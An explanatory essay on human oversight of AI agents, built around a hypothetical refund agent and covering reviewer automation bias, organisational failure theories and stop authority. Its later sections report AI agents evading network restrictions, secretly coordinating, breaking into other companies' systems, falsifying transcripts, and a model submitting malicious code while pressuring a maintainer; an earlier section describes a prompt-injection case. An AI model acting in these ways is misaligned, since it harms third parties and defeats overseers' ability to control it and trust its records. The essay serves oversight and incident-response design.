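If the retailer requires approval first, its agent recommends a refund and an employee approves it. This can prevent a wrong payment, but every customer has to wait for the employee. With monitoring, the agent pays at once while a supervisor watches the refunds. Customers get their money sooner, but the supervisor has to spot a problem before the money leaves. If the retailer checks afterwards, the supervisor reads some of last week's decisions. That is too late to stop a wrong payment, although the retailer can still pay a customer it wrongly refused.

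As users of coding agents gain experience, they tend to shift from approving individual steps to monitoring the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks.

Under any of these arrangements, a reviewer needs enough information to recognise a mistake, the competence to understand it, time to look, and the freedom to disagree with the system.

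### The arithmetic of reviewing refunds

Reviewing 400 decisions a day at three minutes each takes 20 hours, nearly a full working day for three employees. Handling the same requests without the agent would take about 67 hours, so full review uses 30% of the time the agent saves.

Over a year of 250 working days, the review would take 5,000 hours and cost £75,000 at £15 an hour. The agent's 500 wrong payments a year cost only £20,000, so even perfect reviewers would cost almost four times as much as the errors they prevented. The retailer might instead give the whole job to one person, who would have 72 seconds per decision in an eight-hour day.

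Reviewing only the largest 2%, or eight decisions a day, takes 24 minutes, but nobody sees the other 392. The agent makes two wrong payments a day. If mistakes are equally likely at every size, the reviewer will see one about every five weeks. Checking the largest refunds still makes sense because each mistake there costs the most, but a fraudster who works out the threshold can stay below it.

The retailer could spend another 24 minutes reviewing eight decisions chosen at random. In a year, that sample would contain about ten of the agent's 500 wrong payments. Recovering ten payments of £40 is worth very little, but the retailer could use the sample to estimate that the agent's true error rate was probably between 0.2% and 0.9%. Checking only the largest refunds would give the retailer no information about the small ones.

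### What the reviewer can see

Reviewers can't see some mistakes in the requests they are asked to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

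Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
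| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but reviewers took about twice as long and rejected slightly more legitimate requests. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas someone reviewing the refund agent would see one wrong payment in 200.

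The retailer could apply the same idea by replacing "Refund £40?" with "This would be the customer's third refund for the same kettle." Its software would have to work this out from the order records, because an agent that had misread the case might also describe it wrongly.

### Competence and confidence

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount evidence against them, can affect experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong.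 For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experimenters had invented the suggestions, so these results do not predict how radiologists would do with a real product.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found a similar problem among programmers. They gave 36 people short programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made an automatic check fail. When the faulty code passed the check, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these faults and beginners 17%, though the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

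Participants who missed a fault were usually confident, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the misses that had a rating. Most had made an additional check, but often one that could not have exposed the fault, such as rerunning the supplied example. Similarly, an employee who confirms that an order exists cannot tell from that check whether the agent applied last year's returns policy.

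*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that automation bias falls when people decide before they see the AI's answer, and that explanations help when an answer is easier to check than to work out. The retailer could hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has read the complaint and chosen an outcome. The reviewer would then be doing most of the original job, so each case might take closer to ten minutes than three.

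### Approval becomes a habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve many of its commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company running the study replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

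An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six commands that the automated check had missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might have been more careful. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

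Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, carried out over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over that period.

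Updates to the agents during those months may have given the reviewers good reason to relax, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality to check this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), however, software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when short of time. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval.

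A more accurate agent can make this problem worse. At an error rate of 0.5%, the retailer's reviewer sees 199 correct payments for every wrong one, and at 0.1% the reviewer sees 999. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that alertness fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

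### When output doubles and review does not

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers went from proposing an average of 21.2 code changes a month to 44.3. The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of changes, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

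The share of changes that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. Despite the drop in human review, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise.

This result challenges the view that human review is indispensable. Much of the lost review may have caught little, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people would have found. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show that the code was as good as before, because developers reverse a change only if someone notices a fault and decides to act. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Even if the share of changes reversed stays stable, a larger number of changes can mean more faults in total, and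 the number of reversals per developer rose by an estimated 40%.

The company's records also show why managers should not count approvals as evidence of oversight. About half of changes were approved without comment both before and after the increase, while reviews with comments became much rarer. Automated review may not relieve the pressure on the people who still review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said the volume of AI-assisted code led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. Those who used AI to help review code did not report less difficulty keeping up.

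### Freedom to disagree, and who takes the blame

A reviewer who spots a mistake may still let it through if objecting is hard work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If the retailer's reviewers can approve a refund with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, they will probably approve too many. A target of 50 decisions an hour would have a similar effect.

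Some reviewers have so little time or power that their main function is to take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. An Observer column about Elish's work, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

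The retailer's lone reviewer, with 72 seconds per decision, is in a similar position. If fraudsters trick the agent into paying 300 false claims, the reviewer's name will be in the log beside every one. Managers could discipline the reviewer and leave the agent and the workload unchanged. Before blaming anyone, they should ask whether a competent person with the same screen and 72 seconds would have caught the fraud, which is a separate question from legal liability.

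In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green makes the broader criticism that people cannot reliably protect the public from a flawed algorithm, so requiring them to oversee it creates a false sense of security. Officials can adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, then avoid accountability for the harm because a person was supposed to be checking. A company's board would make the same mistake by approving a poor refund agent because "a human signs off every payment".

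### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, which do not include the refund agent. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

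- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer independently missed half of the false matches, a quarter would get past both. More would get past if both reviewers tended to misjudge the same images.

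Article 14 covers most of what a reviewer needs, but it does not set a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. It also mentions automation bias, which is unusual, and requires providers to enable awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this provision.

Reviewers may miss an AI system's errors even after training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 in which doctors diagnosed invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. Some received correct suggestions, and others received suggestions with serious errors planted in them. NEJM Clinician reports that all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

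### Where review works

Human reviewers can catch enough errors to be useful, so Green's criticism is too sweeping if it means that they never do. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical AI system, and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified the fabrications, and the doctors and AI together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists had the expertise to judge AMIE's answers and could question it, and it corrected itself when they asked about a fabrication.

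People also seem to engage more when they review a whole plan instead of a stream of small steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Users may reject some plans more out of taste than concern for safety, but the rejections show that they don't approve everything out of habit.

Review therefore suits decisions where mistakes are visible, cases are few and the customer can wait. The retailer might receive three refund requests a week from business customers for more than £2,000 each. An employee could spend half an hour on each, examining the photographs and phoning the buyer. The payment software can handle the simplest visible mistakes, such as a refund larger than the purchase price.

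The retailer can also measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Over several months, it could slip 100 deliberately wrong recommendations into their work, with the payment software set to block them. If the reviewers caught 60, the retailer could estimate that they would catch between 50% and 70% of similar mistakes. It could then compare the value of those catches with the £75,000 a year that full review would cost.

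## How can an organisation notice failures it did not foresee?

The retailer can test how well its reviewers catch known kinds of mistake by planting wrong recommendations, but it cannot plant a mistake that nobody has imagined. Researchers who study nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and spacecraft have argued since the 1980s about whether any organisation can reliably catch failures it did not foresee.

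### Accidents that nobody can design out

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that accidents in some systems were inevitable, however well people ran them. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) starts with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. An indicator light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Other readings suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency supply. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but nobody had prepared for the combination.

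Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not intend and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little time to intervene. A system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent. Extra safeguards may not help, since each one is another part that can fail or mislead the operators. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

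The retailer's refund system has both properties on a small scale. Its three agents deal with the same customers, and it issues refunds instantly, which leaves no time to reconsider them. Holding each refund for a day would loosen the coupling and give the retailer time to catch even failures it had not predicted.

### Crews that do better than expected

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, including US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Serious accidents on carriers are rare, even though planes land in quick succession on a short, moving deck and the Navy regularly replaces much of the young crew.

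Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* attributes such records to the way people work. Staff treat a small failure as a possible sign of a larger one and distrust simple explanations. In an emergency, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. In one well-known story, a seaman on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, the officers commended the seaman at a formal ceremony.

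The lost tool was a near miss, a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. Reporting it meant admitting carelessness and interrupting the whole ship's work. If the officers had punished the seaman, the next person to lose a tool might have kept quiet.

The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, which weakens its findings because other organisations may have had the same habits and still suffered accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear weapons system, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. He found a long series of near misses and concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better than the Berkeley group's.

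It is hard to prove either side wrong, because Perrow's supporters can say that a plant without accidents has not run long enough to have one, and the other side can say that a plant that had an accident was never a high-reliability organisation. A company can still follow both sides' practical advice by loosening the links in its systems and training its staff to look for small failures.

### How deviations become normal

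An organisation can notice a warning and still learn the wrong lesson from it. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold.

Engineers had known since 1981 that the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets were being damaged in flight. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how they responded. The design allowed for no damage, so the engineers investigated, decided that the seals had enough margin to work anyway, and approved the next flight. When later flights came back with similar or worse damage, each safe return made the next approval easier. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Each decision followed NASA's procedures and used the previous one as a precedent, so managers did not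 have to break the rules for this to happen.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. Those discussing the launch had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged seals. When the presidential commission on the accident later looked at every flight, it found damage on all four flights with seal temperatures below 66°F (19°C), but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The pattern was already in NASA's records, but people could see it only by including the flights without damage.

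The retailer could make the same mistake. Suppose the agent approves a refund in March without checking the customer's photograph. The kettle really was broken, so the retailer loses nothing. By June the agent has done this 50 times without a loss, and staff call it a quirk. These cases show that most customers are honest, but not that the agent can safely skip the check. To guard against this, the retailer could list before launch the behaviours that count as faults even when the refund is correct.

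### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

Like Perrow's systems, AI agents interact in ways that nobody planned, act faster than people can follow, and produce so many harmless oddities that staff may start to ignore them.

AI systems can change much faster than aircraft. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, and what engineers learn from one aircraft usually applies to the others. A company may replace the model behind its AI agent within a year. The new model may fail less often but in unfamiliar ways, so a long safe record with the old one offers limited reassurance. Officers on an aircraft carrier can also defer to a petty officer who has seen thousands of landings, but nobody has comparable experience with a newly released model.

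Unlike a valve, an AI agent can also interfere with the evidence about its own behaviour. But engineers can run an agent through the same situation a thousand times, while NASA could not repeat the Challenger launch.

Safeguards can also move a problem to somewhere nobody is monitoring, as Paz argues about regulation. If the retailer caps cash refunds, fraudsters may ask for free replacement kettles instead. A manager who watched only the refund total would think the cap had solved the problem. Paz therefore recommends that organisations treat each rule as a hypothesis and keep checking its effects.

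### Two months at OpenAI

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing bypassed restrictions on internet access, communicated with each other when they were supposed to work separately, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No one directed the individual steps.

People at OpenAI noticed something wrong three times before the Hugging Face break-in of 11–13 July. The table draws on the company's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

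| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
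| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to a shared software service | They took the service offline, closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led investigators to login details from the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face, and went public on 21 July |

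The agents posted their first message on 12 May, and a team noticed the activity about two weeks later. The company took roughly another 55 days to connect its agents to the break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues refer to a July audit, which OpenAI describes as a security alert on 19 July and the investigation that followed.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. That may be true in general, but OpenAI's longest delay came after people had detected something. The information did not reach anyone who understood what it meant and could act on it.

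OpenAI's partial explanation is that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising a problem may take experts from several teams. In the response of 5 July, for example, the responders closed the weaknesses they had found. This was sensible security work, but it did not stop the agents from getting round restrictions and helping one another do so. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access.

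The same thing could happen at the retailer. Customer service hears that refunds have become surprisingly easy to get, finance sees total refunds rise by 8%, and the IT team sees more blocked payments. Each team has a harmless explanation for what it sees. Someone would have to see all three changes to suspect that a trick was spreading among customers. A shared log of oddities and a half-hour meeting each week might be enough to bring them together.

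### Could OpenAI have known?

Warnings look clearer after an accident. Staff who run thousands of tests see a lot of strange behaviour, and a company that stopped work each time would get little done. To judge the decisions of May and June fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar reports turned out to be harmless.

That defence is weaker for 5 July, when responders found that a shared service had been taken over at administrator level. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

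Each side of the debate about accidents can explain part of what happened. Perrow's theory fits the start of the incident, when a service that many separate tests used to install software became a link between them, and the agents combined weaknesses nobody had known about. Probably no one could have predicted that exact sequence. The research on high reliability fits what followed, because people saw warnings and the organisation did not fully act on them. OpenAI therefore had a good chance of preventing the later break-in at Hugging Face.

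OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It had such monitors before the incident, but they did not run on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, it had improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so the system may still miss a different failure. If "more than a day" means only a day or two, the alert would have come about six weeks after employees first saw the problem.

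A change to the rules may therefore matter as much as the better monitor. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert counted as severe, they would have been expected to pause the test unless they could confirm that the alert was false.

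### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down.

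The investigators' visit was planned to last only two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer their questions and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. Even then, they could not read everything themselves and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. This supports Dykstra's advice to take evidence from a source other than the agent. At the retailer, the payment software should record each refund so staff can compare that record with the agent's account.

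METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where noted. METR also admits that some drafting decisions were affected by its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings.

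METR investigated why the agents behaved as they did. It did not cover the events of May, OpenAI's own investigation process, its planned remedies, or why the company took two months to understand the behaviour. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, but the public account of who knew what and when comes mainly from OpenAI.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. It would also be useful to ask who in the organisation saw the first sign, whom they told, and what happened next.

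### A failure of the model or of the company?

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, chose the incident for its first thematic brief. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that could lead to a loss of control. An AI system must have a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it to. Bengio says all three came together that summer. The panel warns that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

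Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats the incident mainly as a failure of the model rather than of corporate oversight. They argue that this makes a company's misbehaviour look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from ordinary legal liability. California took up the question of liability when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

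The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, because the panel also says that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. But emphasis affects whether investigators study how the model was trained or ask why a report from May had so little effect on the organisation. An investigation that does only one of these could leave part of the problem in place.

### Searching old records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The Center for AI Safety also reported that agents from both companies broke into other companies' systems. Anthropic already had the evidence in its files, but did not recognise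 it until it learned from another company's incident what to look for.

Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000. If Anthropic had read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random, it would have had less than a 3% chance of seeing any of the four. Random checks are good for estimating how often common mistakes occur, but they will usually miss something this rare. One search may also not be enough. If the fourth incident, which was discovered later, was already in the transcripts, the first search missed at least a quarter of the cases.

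The retailer can search its records in the same way. Suppose it learns in October that some customers get refunds by claiming that a manager has already approved them. It can search the year's 100,000 requests for similar claims, including those that were refused and those where the refund seemed correct, to find out when the trick began and how often it worked. It can do this only if it has kept the messages. They contain personal information, so the retailer should decide in advance how long to keep them and who may read them.

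An organisation can also test its explanation of a failure by reproducing the failure. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. AISI says no harm resulted.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, so it seems doubtful that the model attacked because it thought the target was imaginary. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

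In October, Anthropic published its own response, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Other developers can use this unusually frank account to search their records for similar behaviour.

### Making problems easy to report

People report near misses when doing so is easy and safe. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others in US aviation. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA does not regulate pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns.

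The retailer could give staff a form for recording what happened, what could have happened, and what stopped it. If the payment software blocks a £4,000 refund, the retailer loses nothing, but staff should still report that the agent tried to pay it. They should also be able to report something odd without proving that it matters. The reviewer who reads eight random decisions a day is well placed to make such reports.

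Some near misses are easy to count automatically. Suppose the payment software blocks two refunds a week on average. If the blocks occur independently, eight or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 900. The retailer could decide in advance that eight blocks in a week will trigger an investigation, so that staff don't have to debate whether to investigate when they are busy.

A rise in reports can be good news, since staff may have become more willing to speak up. Managers who set a target of fewer near misses will probably get fewer reports, whether or not the agent improves. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about how often an organisation stops its systems, since frequent stops may reflect either vigilance or poor earlier safeguards. They suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge.

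Organisations also need to protect dissent. A new employee in customer service might notice that the AI agent refunds anyone who mentions a lawyer, while their manager earns a bonus for closing cases quickly. That employee should be able to report the problem to someone outside the department and receive a written answer within, say, five working days. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose keeping objectors' names out of public records, so that junior staff can object without being punished for it later.

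### Measuring the time to understanding

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording the time between an important signal and an adequate assessment of it. An organisation can learn more by splitting this time into how long a problem existed before anyone noticed it and how long people then took to understand it.

At OpenAI, the first part took about two weeks, counting from the first message, and the second took about eight. Better detection could have shortened only the first part. If the retailer received its first complaint about a strange refund on Monday 2 March and understood the cause on Friday 20 March, the second part would cover 15 working days and 6,000 requests. Knowing this could help a manager see the value of faster investigation.

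People often recognise the first signal only in hindsight, so a company that wants a good figure can choose a later signal as the starting point for the measure. To prevent this, the retailer could keep the original complaints and alerts with their dates, and ask someone outside the team to choose the starting point after each incident.

### Sharing incidents and reporting them to the state

Some failures are too rare for one organisation to see a pattern. The summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, makes the same point about countries. If a fault affects one refund in 100,000, the retailer will see it about once a year and may dismiss it as a fluke. A vendor with 500 similar customers could see it about ten times a week, but only if those customers report it.

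The law now requires companies that develop the most advanced models to share some information about safety incidents. California's SB 53 requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours. Neither deadline applies to a shop that only uses an AI agent.

These deadlines would not have shortened the two months at OpenAI, because they start only once the developer recognises an incident. California's runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, and New York's from when the developer determines that one has occurred. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day, well within either limit.

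The laws also focus on serious incidents. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The activity that employees noticed in May would probably not have qualified. A developer can meet every deadline without reporting the near misses that could warn other companies.

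## Who must be able to stop the system?

Spotting a failure limits the damage only if someone has the power to act. Stop authority is the recognised power of a named person or body to halt a system, release or training run. Suppose an employee at the retailer notices on a Friday evening that the refund agent is approving every request. The payment software has a switch that suspends refunds, but only the head of customer service may use it, and they are away until Monday. Even with the daily cap of £50,000, the retailer could lose £150,000 by Sunday night, three times what its board agreed to risk in a single incident.

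The retailer could instead let anyone on the shift suspend refunds. A needless stop would cost about £1,000 a day, because staff would spend 67 hours handling the 400 requests themselves, at £15 an hour. If a timely stop saves £50,000, stopping for a day is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 2%. So the employee doesn't need to be sure there is an attack, or to know the cause. Restarting the agent can wait for someone more senior who has seen the evidence.

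Stopping a system is riskier when people depend on it from minute to minute, as they do on one that dispatches ambulances. People could die if it stops, so it needs a tested fallback before anyone can safely switch it off.

### How organisations give control away

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people lose control because organisations give it to AI, not because AI takes it. Organisations delegate one task at a time until nobody is in a position to say no. The retailer might let its agent draft replies, then pay small refunds, then larger ones. Each step could look sensible even though nobody had decided who may switch the agent off.

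The same thing can happen to a whole industry. Developers build the most advanced models and decide when to release them. Independent evaluators can issue warnings but cannot stop development or release, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. Each developer can slow its own work but not its rivals', so all of them may move faster than any of them thinks wise. Money already committed makes stopping harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026.

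Their distinction between technical and institutional control explains what went wrong at the retailer on Friday evening. The retailer had technical control, because the switch worked, but it lacked institutional control, because nobody present had permission to use it. The opposite can happen if a manager has the authority to stop an agent but nobody can find the access key it runs on.

Rosenbacke and colleagues focus on institutional control and accept that it depends on technical control. Control being "given away" is only part of the explanation, because no change of management would let a company guarantee how a language model interprets a message.

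They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people in the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do if AI systems produce new ones too quickly for people to check them?

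To answer the first question, the organisation must name someone who has the authority to stop the system, not just to recommend a delay. It must also say whether a stop would stay in force if its competitors carried on.

An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a measurable number, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested the stop, the organisation should say so. "We have robust oversight" is inadequate because it includes none of these details. A retailer, for example, could name the head of customer service and a deputy for each shift, and give the date they received the power to stop the system. It could add that the weekend shift suspended refunds in six minutes in October while an outside auditor watched. Staff who know that a test is coming will probably be quicker than usual, so a surprise test would be better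 evidence.

### Records, expiry dates and an outside supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations record each important decision before acting on it. The record shows who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. Someone later adds the outcome to the record.

Suppose the retailer wants to raise its daily cap to £200,000 for a summer sale. Finance supplies a sales forecast, a fraud analyst objects, and the head of customer service overrules the analyst in writing. If fraud occurs in July, the board can see who overrode the warning and why. It should judge whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Punishing every bad result teaches people to avoid difficult cases, as when a surgeon refuses the sickest patients to keep a low death rate.

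A register would also list the AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions the purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. The expiry date is the main addition to an ordinary inventory. Without one, an agent the retailer set up to accept late returns over Christmas could still be accepting them in August if its owner left in February. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents nobody had approved, and only one in five had a process for retiring agents. They call the figures rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

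If each agent had to be renewed yearly, a company with 1,661 agents, the average that technology executives expected to have by 2027, would have to renew six or seven every working day. Busy owners might renew them in bulk without reviewing them. An agent could also expire while its owner is on holiday, so the register should warn a deputy beforehand.

For the leading developers, the proposal goes further. Some have promised to admit outside evaluators, but Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor with the power to stop three things:

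- a training run above a published size
- the release of a model above a published level of capability
- the use of agents outside a closed test environment.

The supervisor would take a concern to a named executive, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. A shared fund would pay the supervisor, so that no developer could cut the supervisor's pay over a disagreement.

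Bank supervision is the model for the power to stop an AI system, and it shows that such a power does little good if the supervisor doesn't use it. The Swiss regulator FINMA raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor's authority would at first rest only on a contract, and a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. To protect the first developers to sign, the supervisor's power to stop training and release would take effect only once enough others had joined.

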